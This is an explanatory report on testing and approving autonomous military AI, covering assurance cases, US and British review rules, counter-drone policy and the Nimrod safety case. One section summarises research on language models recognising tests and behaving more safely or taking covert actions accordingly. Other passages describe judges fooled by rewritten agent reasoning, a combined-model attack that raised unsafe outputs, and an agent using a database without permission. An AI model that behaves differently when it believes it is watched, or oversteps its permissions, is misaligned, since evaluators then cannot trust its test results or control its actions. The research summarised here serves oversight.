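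One such claim limits the system to a stated role and context, such as proposing moves of support units during planning in one theatre. Testers can then sample situations within those limits and report how much of the range they covered. Developers of self-driving cars already declare the roads, weather and speeds for which they designed the car. War is much harder to describe in advance, and an enemy will look for situations that the description left out.

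Testers can also judge every step a system takes, not only its final answer. A planning system might choose a good site for a supply depot after consulting a database it had no permission to use. Only a check of the recorded steps would find the fault. Having people read such records is slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models as judges. The study cites a benchmark in which no judge performed well on every type of task. In another experiment, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues consider such judges better suited to sorting cases for attention than to certifying a system.

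Some rules can run as code that checks each action before it takes effect. For example, a rule might block reassigning a unit within six hours of an attack in which it has a role, unless the operations officer approves. That rule would have caught the missing screen, whatever reasoning led to the proposal. This rule and the battery's boundary are exact enough to put into code, but "protect the main attack" is not.

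Finally, testers can measure how much a system varies between runs. If each of 20 steps has a 2 per cent chance of going differently from the previous run, about a third of runs will diverge (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33), and every later step will start from a different state. The study recommends repeating the same task many times with the same model, tools and starting memory. For example, if a planning system keeps the screening unit in place in 46 of 50 runs, testers can repeat the exercise after six weeks of use, with the memory it has built up. A result of 44 would mean little, because chance alone produces a gap that large more than half the time. But chance produces a gap as large as the one between 46 and 36 only about once in a hundred, so a result of 36 would be a serious warning.

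Measurements like this matter even more when several agents work together. The study cites an analysis in which the effects reported for seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the variation between runs. It also cites an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone. Approving the two models separately would have given a very misleading idea of how safe they were together.

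Richard and colleagues make almost no attempt to recover their eighth assumption, that a person can supervise the system, and they call this the largest gap. They explain that recovering it requires experiments with human operators, which their collection of practices did not cover. It also requires a stable measure of the system's performance against which to judge the operator's trust. The promise that commanders remain in charge of Agent Network depends on this assumption, and an operator's presence is not evidence that she can supervise the system.

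### Models that may recognise a test

Test evidence also loses value if a system behaves differently because it is in a test. The battery's classifier can't reason about its situation, although it may have learned features of the test range. A planning system built on a language model can reason about whether it is being tested, and a military exercise may contain many clues, such as invented countries and units that appear in no real database.

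*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 language models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model to classify them. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real-use transcript, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

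These scores show what models can do when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models detect unprompted, and did not measure whether models act on what they detect. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link spontaneous remarks about being in a test with more refusals and inflated safety scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that such remarks have little effect on behaviour. Both findings could be right if the tests that are easiest to recognise also most clearly call for a refusal.

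Experiments that alter a model's internal signals or its written reasoning are better evidence of cause. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites one where removing a model's reasoning about being in a test could increase its covert actions. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that the size and direction of such effects vary between models. It also cites work suggesting that models may behave more safely because of what they learned about tests during training, even when they don't mention a test. Searching the logs for mentions of tests would miss this.

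*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) points out that a model may act badly because it thinks its surroundings are simulated, which makes it look more dangerous than it is, or act well because it recognises a test of its conduct, which makes it look safer. In that investigation, most of the models considered, in more than half of their runs, whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated. All except GPT-6 Astra said more often that the services were real than that they were simulated.

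Testers can reduce the problem by making tests more like ordinary work. Alt (2026), in *SayDo*, tested whether models controlling a robot would carry out a harmless-sounding instruction that the scene made dangerous, such as putting a *Salmonella* culture in a fridge meant for chemicals. In early versions, models that met the hazard at once often suspected a test, so he put one or two routine tasks first. Developers can also compare tests with real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports how often a language model remarked on being in a test, both in safety tests and in normal traffic. The rates were similar, except in tests of deliberate attempts to break the model's safeguards. This comparison is a useful check on realism, but it can't detect when a model knows it is being tested and doesn't say so.

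Test results can mislead even when no model detects that it is being tested. Alt gave six models the same information about each hazard in several formats. They chose the unsafe action in 14 per cent of episodes when asked in a chat what a robot should do, and in 47 per cent when they controlled a simulated robot arm. Three models with publicly available weights accounted for the increase. In *RT-Safe* (2026), all eight models had more collisions when the simulator kept running while they decided what to do than when it paused. A simulator that paused while the battery classified a track would also make the battery's performance look better than it is.

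A reviewer who suspects that a model recognised its tests can decline to draw a conclusion. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator did so when asked to assess a model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intend.

### Keeping the case current

Since some evidence can come only from use, Richard and colleagues treat the decision to field an agentic system as one that continues for as long as the system is in service. They want evidence to expire under stated conditions and named owners to take charge of the uncertainty that remains. An invented schedule for the battery might include these entries:

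| Assumption | Owner and check | Permission lapses | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft carry working transponders | The air operations officer compares radar tracks with transponder replies every night | After 3 nights without a check | An operator approves every shot |
| The laser measures width to within ten centimetres | The maintenance chief measures a test panel every week | After 14 days without a check | The battery stops automatic fire |
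| Hostile drones fly no faster than 150 kilometres per hour | The intelligence officer reviews each new type of drone | After 90 days, or on sighting a faster drone | The commander moves the parked aircraft and requests a new review |
| The fielded software behaves like the tested version | The programme's chief engineer runs the same recorded tracks through both | After 60 days without a comparison | The crew reinstalls the tested version |

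*Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) proposes similar upkeep for the security of agentic systems, including stated assumptions, assigned responsibility and a visible list of what nobody knows. Dykstra argues that naming an owner is especially important for software agents. A colleague who signs off a change can be questioned and disciplined, but an agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the organisation assigns responsibility to a person.

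One of his proposed measures is "invalidation latency". For the battery, this could mean the time between an assumption becoming false and the airfield withdrawing the permission that depends on it. If technicians check the laser weekly and need two days to report a fault and stop automatic fire, the battery could fire on bad measurements for up to nine days, with an average of five and a half. A daily check would cut the maximum to three days and the average to two and a half. Beyond that, only faster reporting would reduce the delay much further.

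Richard and colleagues describe detecting changes caused by memory with a frozen twin, a copy of the system exactly as testers approved it. Engineers regularly feed a sample of real inputs to both the twin and the fielded system and compare the results. A growing gap shows that accumulated memory has changed the system's behaviour, though not whether the change is for the worse. The twin must stay fixed because a monitor that keeps updating its baseline may miss a slow decline.

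Regulators of medical devices let manufacturers agree on a limited range of future modifications in advance, and the study suggests using the same approach for declared changes. The battery's team might be allowed to add new drone images to the training data as long as results for helicopters don't get worse. Changes to a group of agents need a stricter rule, under which adding or replacing any agent reopens the case for the whole group. In the study's coalition scenario, an ally's system joins a shared network and brings its own rules of engagement and chain of authority. The earlier tests involved a different coalition, though engineers may see the new connection as routine.

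Fielding the battery in stages, starting with a few airfields, limits the harm while evidence accumulates. A major update would return the battery to the first stage. The force should also write the conditions for withdrawal before fielding begins. For example, a single automatic shot at a friendly aircraft could suspend automatic fire at every airfield with that software version until investigators explain the shot. Such a rule would be much harder to agree on after an accident, when several bases already depend on the battery.

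### Approval by default

This upkeep is expensive. If the checks take ten staff-hours a week at each of 100 airfields, they occupy about 25 full-time people, not counting investigations of any problems found. Engineers also have to maintain the frozen twin and store far more data. One expert told Richard and colleagues that automatic checks on an agent's actions involve a trade-off between speed, accuracy and cost. A force may reasonably choose a simpler system without memory, even if it is less capable, because it is cheaper to keep approved.

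A more serious objection is that continuous approval can turn into approval by default. The prospect of gathering evidence during use makes it easier to field a system early. Once units depend on the system, refusing to renew its approval means taking away something that appears to work. Each renewal also seems a small decision compared with the first approval. The counter-drone policy that records a denial as a "risk of inaction" would add to the pressure to renew.

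An approval with no end date is even more permissive than one that expires, because nobody ever has to look at the system again. But an expiry date helps only if something happens when it passes. If automatic fire continues until somebody objects, a busy owner can extend it by doing nothing. Reverting the battery to operator approval for every shot means the owner has to act to restore automatic fire, and the airfield keeps some protection in the meantime. The owner could still sign without reviewing the system, so each renewal should state what the force has learned since the last one.

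Nobody has established how much a system's behaviour must change before the force should retest or withdraw it, so even a conscientious owner has no standard to apply. Richard and colleagues call this calibration and name it as a primary unresolved problem. Until there is a standard, an owner who wants to renew can usually argue that the change is too small to matter.

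## What reviewers require before approval

Approvals under American rules on autonomous weapons have no expiry date. Most of the requirements apply before a weapon enters service, when officials can still refuse it without depriving a unit that relies on it. How much scrutiny a weapon gets at that stage depends first on how officials classify it.

### Which weapons get the extra review

The Department of Defense directive requires realistic testing of every weapon it covers, including semi-autonomous ones. Testers must allow for an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures, and must look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. For all these weapons, the directive also requires retesting after changes and evidence that engineers can quickly reprogram the AI.

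Outside checking varies by programme. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the standards for tests in realistic conditions. The director also approves the test plans for major programmes and any others under the director's oversight, and evaluates whether those weapons have met the standards. A cheap interceptor battery may fall outside both groups. The service that wants it would then have the same testing duties, but fewer outsiders would check how it carried them out.

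Some weapons also need the senior review, in which three top officials must approve the weapon twice. The directive exempts four groups:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed installations or crewed vehicles and ships
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as a radio jammer.

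The airfield's battery belongs to the second group only while it is intercepting an attempted attack that is either time-critical or large enough to saturate the defences. A drone that circles the base for an hour taking photographs may not be attempting an attack, so it is debatable whether the battery may fire at it automatically without senior approval. Under the directive, combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American operations, are responsible for ensuring that exempt weapons are used only for exempt purposes.

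A decision that a weapon is exempt from the stricter senior review must be documented before formal development and again before fielding. A working group with members from the policy, engineering, acquisition, legal and testing offices can advise on whether a weapon needs that review, but only when a service or agency asks. In practice, the organisation that wants the weapon is therefore the first to judge whether it needs the review.

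The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. A planning system that proposes targets to a headquarters but fires nothing can therefore probably enter service without senior review. However, a semi-autonomous weapon can include software that points out possible targets to an operator, so the need for review may depend on whether officials treat such software as part of the weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the department should update its definitions without replacing them.

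### What the three officials verify

Suppose the battery's makers propose a second version that also fires at trucks that launch drones, up to ten kilometres outside the fence. This version attacks as well as intercepts, so it needs the senior review that the airfield's version did not.

The first review comes before formal development, which begins at a set acquisition milestone for major programmes and after engineers have reviewed the preliminary design for others. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. In the second review, before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

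| Subject | What they verify before formal development | What they verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the system, its controls and the training allow it |
| Area and time | The weapon will finish an engagement within the intended limits, or else stop or ask the operator | No separate item |
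| People and objects that are not targets | The design and the planned way of using it account for the risks to them | No separate item |
| Failures and interference | The design minimises their probability and consequences | The safeguards are in place, and somebody is monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for establishing reliability in realistic conditions | Tests have assessed performance in those conditions and shown that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly |
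| Training and controls | No separate item | Operators and commanders have adequate training, and trained operators readily understand the controls |
| AI ethics | Plans exist for following the department's principles | Use of the AI will be consistent with the principles |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The first review, when officials mostly have drawings and plans, is the cheapest time to find out that a test programme cannot support its claim. If the team for the truck-hunting version plans 300 trials and claims one wrongful shot in 10,000 nights, simple arithmetic shows that the trials are too few. The officials can then ask for a narrower claim, an extra safeguard or a different kind of evidence before the team has spent its budget.

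The fielding list has no separate item on whether the finished weapon stays within its area or avoids harming people who are not targets. The directive's general testing duties cover the first point and the legal review should cover the second, but officials could tick every item on the list without looking at either result directly. The list also requires that tests have "assessed" reliability, to a depth that suits the harm an error could do, but it sets no pass mark. Two groups of officials could therefore see the same failure rate for the truck-hunting version and reach opposite decisions while both following the directive.

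Neither list includes an assurance case. One office can satisfy the officials on cybersecurity and another on boundary keeping without anyone noticing that both conclusions assume genuine satellite signals. The directive also does not require the officials to record why they found the evidence sufficient. Someone reviewing a modified version three years later may know that earlier officials approved the original, but not which assumption persuaded them.

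That gap matters because a modified weapon needs a new senior review only if it falls outside the scope of the earlier approval. The directive lists five changes that can take it outside that scope: substantially different algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures. Retraining a classifier could change the algorithm a great deal or hardly at all, and the directive gives no measure of "substantially". The next reviewers could compare the new version with a written account of what the first approval relied on, if there were one.

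A team also can't avoid the second review by calling its weapon a prototype. Fielding includes any operational use, whatever the programme's acquisition route, but excludes tests, exercises and experiments. If the truck-hunting version goes to a real airfield "for experimentation" during a period of drone attacks, the three officials ought to ask whether it is there for an experiment or for operational use.

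### Waivers and what Congress learns

When there is an urgent military need, any of the four senior officials involved in the reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them. The directive does not define "urgent". The waiver covers the senior reviews, but not the separate duties to test the weapon, train its operators and have lawyers review it. A weapon that skips the senior reviews should therefore still have a test report, though nobody at the top of the department has to have read it.

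The Congressional Research Service lists three duties to inform Congress, each in an annual defence authorisation act:

- Section 251 of the act for fiscal 2024 gives the secretary 30 days to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive, with a description and the reasons.
- Section 1066 of the act for fiscal 2025 requires a yearly report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
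- Section 1061 of the act for fiscal 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver.

These reporting duties inform Congress but give it no vote on a particular weapon. Congress is notified when a weapon skips the review by waiver, but a weapon that its sponsor has classified as exempt needs no waiver and so prompts no notification. The yearly report might include exempt weapons, depending on how the department interprets "lethal autonomous weapon systems". According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing such weapons, so nobody outside government can work out how often the three officials refuse one.

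A directive is also easier to change than a law. In 2026 a Senate committee proposed writing the senior review into law, which would stop the department from dropping it by revising its own rules. That year the Senate Armed Services Committee also backed a separate provision that may have the opposite effect. Section 917 of its authorisation bill for fiscal 2027 would create a robotic and autonomous systems command with its own budget line and authority over operational testing, The National Law Review reports. Only the Senate version of the bill contains the provision.

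The department might not wait for Congress to legislate. The November memo on the planned Autonomous Warfare Command sets 31 December 2026 as the date for conferring with Congress about "service-like authorities". Under the memo, Vincent reports, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass legislation. It isn't clear whether those authorities would let the new command test its own weapons.

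### A revision that is overdue

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered a revision of the directive. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, he gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June, until 3 September, and told it to review the directive every year after that. News coverage up to early December 2026 contains no report of a revised directive. The Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it, since it has to notify the defence committees of a change but not the public. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the best guide to what reviewers must ask for.

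It is also uncertain whether the revision will tighten or loosen the directive. The memorandum's policy on assurance requires national security agencies to use AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and to test it for security and reliability. But its overall aim is faster adoption, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* notes that the memorandum revokes some of the Biden administration's restrictions. A revised directive could keep all the testing duties and still weaken the review considerably, for instance by widening the exemptions or allowing a less senior official to grant waivers.

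### The British approach

*JSP 936* (2024), the British Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, applies to AI in planning software as well as in missiles, so it covers the kind of command-and-control system that the American directive probably leaves out. Teams rate the risk of each project, and projects with higher ratings need approval from someone more senior. Each major defence organisation also has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees how it applies the ministry's ethical principles for AI.

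British defence engineers were also writing assurance cases long before *JSP 936*. Under Defence Standard 00-056, the ministry's main safety standard, a contractor supports its safety claims with a safety case for a specific use in a specific environment. A British reviewer of the airfield's battery could therefore expect the argument to name the environment. She could reject the case for a coastal base because its argument was about a desert, even if every test result was good.

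Scaling scrutiny to risk makes sense, because software that schedules vehicle repairs does not need a year of review. But the team rates the risk early, when it knows least about the system. It might rate software that tracks ships around a naval group as low risk because the software fires nothing, although how it labels a ship could later determine whether a captain opens fire. The project would then go to a more junior approver, who may be less likely to question the rating. American exemptions have the same weakness, since in both countries an early classification determines how closely anyone will examine the evidence against it.

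### What a lawyer needs from testers

Governments also have to establish that a new weapon is lawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires any party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Britain is a party. The United States is not, but the Department of Defense directive requires a legal review whenever a service intends to acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The review must address the law of war in particular.

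The treaty contains no waiver, but it leaves the procedure to each government and doesn't require anyone to publish the result. Nobody outside a government can easily tell whether a review was thorough.

Some of the legal questions hardly involve software. A lawyer can tell from the design whether a treaty bans the type of warhead, or whether the warhead would cause needless suffering. It is much harder to decide whether a crew can direct the weapon at a specific military target and limit its effects as the law requires. For a rifle or an artillery shell, she can consult tables of accuracy at each range. But the effects of an autonomous air-defense battery depend on how its classifier identifies passing objects, so she needs the testers to report several things that an overall score leaves out.

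A reviewer needs the errors broken down by type, because the overall score does not show how serious they are. The air-defence battery's software labelled 2,940 of 3,000 recorded tracks correctly, or 98 per cent. If the other 60 were gulls that it mistook for drones, the errors would waste missiles and scatter debris. If ten of the 60 were helicopters, and the recordings contained only 200 helicopters, the software would have misread one helicopter in 20.

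She also needs to know how firmly the tests support each figure. The laser guard blocked automatic fire in all 60 repeat passes by crewed aircraft with their transponders off. Sixty passes without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 5 per cent, so telling her that "the guard has never failed" would mislead her. The testers should also tell her what they did not test, such as head-on approaches in drizzle, where only eleven flights had taken place.

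Finally, the lawyer needs to know what happens after an error. A wrong label matters less if the operator has eight seconds and a clear display than two seconds and a list of codes. The lawyer should also see where missiles and fragments land when the battery fires correctly, because people on the ground may be in danger even when the target is a hostile drone.

A weapon's effects can be foreseeable even if it makes errors, and the law sets no acceptable failure rate. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021 that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. By that standard, an air-defence battery that consistently misreads one helicopter in 20 in fog is easier to assess than one with a better average whose errors follow no pattern that anyone can find. A lawyer reviewing the first battery can advise against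 automatic fire in fog, but she couldn't identify a similar restriction for the second.

The treaty's phrase "some or all circumstances" allows for that limited answer. She might find the battery lawful over closed airspace at night but unlawful in automatic mode beside a civilian flying club. The commander must make other legal judgements, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. That depends on the particular attack, so a lawyer in the capital cannot decide it in advance.

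Timing is also a problem. A preliminary legal review takes place before formal development, when no trained classifier may exist. The full review comes before fielding, but later retraining could change the error rates the lawyer relied on. She can guard against this by stating the figures in her advice, for example "lawful provided that the software labels no more than one crewed aircraft in 1,000 as hostile". Engineers who retrain the classifier would then know when they had to consult her again.

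### Speed and scrutiny in the counter-drone memorandum

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone systems treats review as a source of danger. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), a report on the original version, quotes a spokesman for Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon-led body for countering drones. He said a fast-moving threat left no room for "a slow-moving bureaucracy".

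According to the release in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, the memorandum gives every approval step a named owner, a timetable and a way to escalate disputes. Lawyers should generally finish a required review within 10 days of receiving the information they need. A single process for authorising tested systems to operate on military networks is supposed to cut approval times from months to days or weeks.

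The argument for approving a system quickly can be strong. Suppose each of 100 airfields suffers a damaging drone attack once in 1,000 nights on average, and an autonomous air-defence battery at each airfield would stop 80 per cent of these attacks. If reviewers spend 30 more nights testing the battery, the airfields will suffer an average of three attacks in that time, and the batteries would have stopped 2.4 of them.

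Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the battery has a hidden fault that makes it fire at a crewed aircraft once in 500 nights, instead of once in 10,000. The extra month of testing would find the fault four times out of five. In a year of use across the 100 airfields, a battery with an undetected fault would fire about 73 wrongful shots, compared with fewer than four for a sound one. Given the chances that the fault exists and that testing finds it, the delay prevents an average of about 5.5 wrongful shots (0.1 × 0.8 × 69), so on these figures the extra month is well worth having.

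But the force would presumably suspend automatic fire after the first wrongful shot rather than carry on for a year. The delay would then prevent only about 0.08 of a wrongful shot on average, which is too little benefit for a delay that lets 2.4 attacks succeed. The case for approving quickly depends heavily on whether somebody will notice an error, report it and switch the system off everywhere. A force that wants fast approvals should be willing to fund that monitoring first. A reviewer might still want the month's delay if the airfield shared its airspace with civil traffic, because even one mistake could kill everyone aboard an airliner.

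The memorandum's interim approvals offer a way to avoid much of this choice. The airfields could use the battery while the tests continue, with an operator approving every shot. If it stopped 60 per cent of attacks in that mode, the month's delay in allowing automatic fire would let only 0.6 of an additional attack through. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, operators can use a system under an interim approval while others complete the longer-term documents. Interim approvals can also have a time limit, unlike approvals under the autonomous weapons directive.

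Reusing earlier approvals is riskier. The services may not repeat a weapon safety review of the same system, in the same configuration and for the same use, unless a material change creates a new risk. This is sensible if someone competent decides which changes are material. A separate principle is broader. According to ExecutiveGov, when another service or federal agency has already cleared a component, configuration, use, test result or safeguard, approvers must use the existing documents to speed up approvals for commanders who face the same threat.

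Approving components one at a time can miss differences between sites. A desert base and a coastal base may face the same quadcopter, but only the coastal base has gliders nearby. Separate approval can also miss problems in how the components work together. One service might have approved the radar, another the interceptor and a third the classifier without anyone testing the three together. A small delay in the radar's output could then leave the classifier with too little time.

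The task force could help with this. Vincent reports that it will keep a central store of technical data, common hazard assessments, approved safeguards and threat intelligence for weapon safety reviews. If each entry recorded the weather, traffic and software version, a reviewer could see within an hour that the desert tests included no gliders. Storing only the conclusions would make it easier to reuse an approval in conditions where the evidence no longer applied.

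The memorandum also treats approvals and rejections unequally. An official who rejects a request must send the task force a signed explanation. The published accounts mention no similar duty to explain an approval. Requiring reasons is a good way to discourage lazy refusals, and it would discourage lazy approvals just as well. An official who has a doubt about the gliders must now defend it in writing to an organisation whose job is to remove delays, but can apparently approve the request without mentioning the doubt.

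Vincent reports that the corrected version of 5 November requires components to send completed legal reviews to the department's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. The first version named a deputy general counsel instead, and included a line, since dropped, under which that deputy would have helped to coordinate a fielding review. The change may be only administrative, because the adviser just passes on finished reviews. However, any doubts the lawyers raise now reach the general counsel through the task force, which is pressing for speed.

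The basic safeguards remain on paper. According to the department's release, the memorandum changes no rules on how units use counter-drone systems in operations and authorises no violation of law. ExecutiveGov reports that a delivery counts as a success under the memorandum only if operators have the training and permissions to use the system lawfully and safely. Vincent (2026) reports in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* that federal agencies reached an agreement in November on dealing with drones while protecting civilian safety. Whether these commitments hold will depend on individual officials, who have 30 days to decide and must fill in a form if they refuse.

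### Who judges a model reliable enough

All these reviews assume that the government decides whether the evidence is good enough. In February 2026 a supplier, Anthropic, challenged that assumption by refusing to let the Pentagon use its Claude language models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough for such weapons, and said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving the models.

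The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. It denied wanting to build weapons that operate without human involvement, but insisted that a supplier could not decide which lawful uses were acceptable. It then blacklisted the company. A US appeals court had upheld the blacklisting by the start of October 2026, according to a headline listed with C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). That ruling concerns how the government may treat a supplier, so it does not settle whether the company was right about its models.

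Anthropic's position rests partly on its knowledge of the model. As the developer, it trains the model, sees its failures first and has run tests that customers may never hear about. The department's 2024 testing manual excluded generative AI, so in early 2026 the government had no settled method of its own for proving the company wrong. Other suppliers also limit how their products are used. For example, an aircraft engine maker sets a maximum operating temperature and doesn't accept blame for failures caused by exceeding it.

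The Pentagon's strong reply is that reliability is a property of the whole weapon. A model too erratic to fire a missile on its own might be acceptable behind a laser guard, a fixed boundary and an operator, and the supplier may not know about any of these. Anthropic also can't weigh the risk of using the model against the risk to troops who go without it, and nobody elected the company to do so. A contractual ban would still apply even if government testers later got excellent results. A company also has commercial and reputational interests that may not match the public's.

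Who controls a model also matters once units depend on it. Under the June memorandum, as Mondaq summarises it, agencies must use contracts to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it. This would protect a force from losing a system during a battle, and could help keep test evidence valid, since a supplier could no longer change the model without the reviewers' knowledge. But it could also stop a supplier from switching off a model after finding a dangerous fault in it. The directive requires unintended behaviour to be corrected quickly, and the supplier may be the only one able to correct a commercial model. The contract would have to specify who can order a correction and how quickly it must be made.

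The dispute combines two questions that a contract could separate: whether the supplier must tell reviewers what it knows about the model's failures, and whether it may forbid a use. The Pentagon's case is strongest on forbidding uses, because a reviewer who can see the complete weapon is better placed to judge it than the maker of one component. But reviewers need the supplier to be candid about the model's failures. If the supplier, which knows the model best, says it isn't reliable enough for a use, that is a defeater, and a reviewer who approves the weapon anyway should have to answer it with evidence.

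Blacklisting may make that kind of warning rarer. The June memorandum also directs agencies to terminate contracts with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. A sales director with a large contract at stake may not want to risk reporting a weakness, and reviewers would then not learn of it. She may be reluctant even if the department says, reasonably, that suppliers who only report weaknesses are not refusing anything and have nothing to fear.

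## How an assurance case is checked, and how checking fails

Reviewers have to find most of the weaknesses in an assurance case themselves, because the people who wrote it usually want the system approved. The size of a case makes this difficult. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) notes that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. If one of those documents contains the decisive fault, a reviewer who opens 40 of them at random has about one chance in ten of finding it.

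Tim Kelly of the University of York called part of this work "industrial archaeology", because reviewers first have to dig the argument out of the text. Yu and colleagues note that this effort can leave reviewers checking presentation instead of reasoning. Bloomfield and Rushby want reviewers to understand why the system should have the claimed properties, then look closely at selected parts. They don't expect reviewers to rebuild the case or examine every detail. A good procedure helps reviewers choose which parts to examine.

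### Reviewing a weak argument

Suppose the supplier of the airfield's counter-drone battery submits a short assurance case. The claim is that the battery is safe in service. The evidence is a report on 300 non-hostile tracks, none of which the battery engaged. The argument is that a battery with no failures in trials is safe in service.

The reviewer starts with the claim, because "safe in service" could mean many things. *MASSC Issue 3*, the British military's manual on safety cases for aircraft, requires such a claim to define the system, what counts as acceptably safe, the type of operation and the environment. The supplier commits to version 3.2 of the software, at most one shot at a crewed aircraft in 10,000 nights, automatic fire, and a coastal airfield near a gliding club. The trials took place in a desert, so the reviewer needs to check whether their results apply to that airfield.

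Next she tests the inference. For the conclusion to follow, there must be enough trials, and the range must resemble the airfield. There are far too few trials, since 300 clean tracks exclude only failure rates above about 1 per cent. The supplier replies that the laser guard makes up the difference. But the guard's test plan cites the classifier's clean record to justify a short programme, so each half of the argument depends on the other. Nobody would notice this circularity from reading only one half.

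She then traces the 300 back to the range's logs, which contain 340 non-hostile tracks. The test team had left out 40 as "range anomalies", and in two of those the battery fired at a friendly drone. With all 340 included, the highest failure rate that the trials can't exclude rises from 1 per cent to about 1.8 per cent. She also finds in the logs that the battery was running version 3.0. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from a British network of safety engineers, recommends explicitly referencing the source of every claim and justifying any evidence that comes from different conditions than the claim covers, but the supplier had done neither.

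To strengthen the case, the supplier adds a simulation and a second team's analysis of the recordings. All three pieces of evidence agree, so the reviewer asks what could make them all wrong at once. All three rely on the same list for the true identity of each track, which range staff compiled from transponder replies. They also leave out any track the staff couldn't identify, so a light aircraft with a dead transponder would be missing from all three.

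She also looks for defeaters, and asks people outside the supplier's team to suggest some. *MASSC Issue 3* requires consultation with operators and maintainers, who often know most about how people actually use a system. In this case a range safety officer mentions a sensible rule that kept crewed aircraft at least two kilometres from any drone. The rule meant that no helicopter ever crossed behind a drone, when the radar might merge the two tracks, so more trials under the same rule wouldn't help.

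Finally, she records her decision and what remains unresolved. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a "sentencing statement" in which reviewers describe their understanding of the system and its problems, their assessment of the case and their decision. Hers might read:

> Desert trials of version 3.0 produced two wrongful shots in 340 tracks and do not support automatic fire at this airfield. Separate crew trials support 90 days' use with an operator approving every shot. Doubts remain about aircraft without transponders and tracks that cross, and the programme's chief engineer is responsible for both.

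The trial evidence survives the review, but it supports a much smaller claim than the one the supplier made.

### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire in flight over Helmand Province, Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, called it Britain's biggest loss of service personnel in one incident since the Falklands War, and "a pure technical failure". The aircraft was crewed and had virtually no autonomy, but it had a military safety case whose failure is unusually well documented.

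Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the official inquiry into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230. He concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and collected in a bay beside a fuel tank, where a hot-air duct ignited it. Engineers had created this danger in three stages. They fitted the original duct in about 1969, added to it in about 1979 and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The review's executive summary appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

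Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft. BAE Systems, which supported the Nimrod, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team did the third, with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser. The case took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of Haddon-Cave's review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave called the case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

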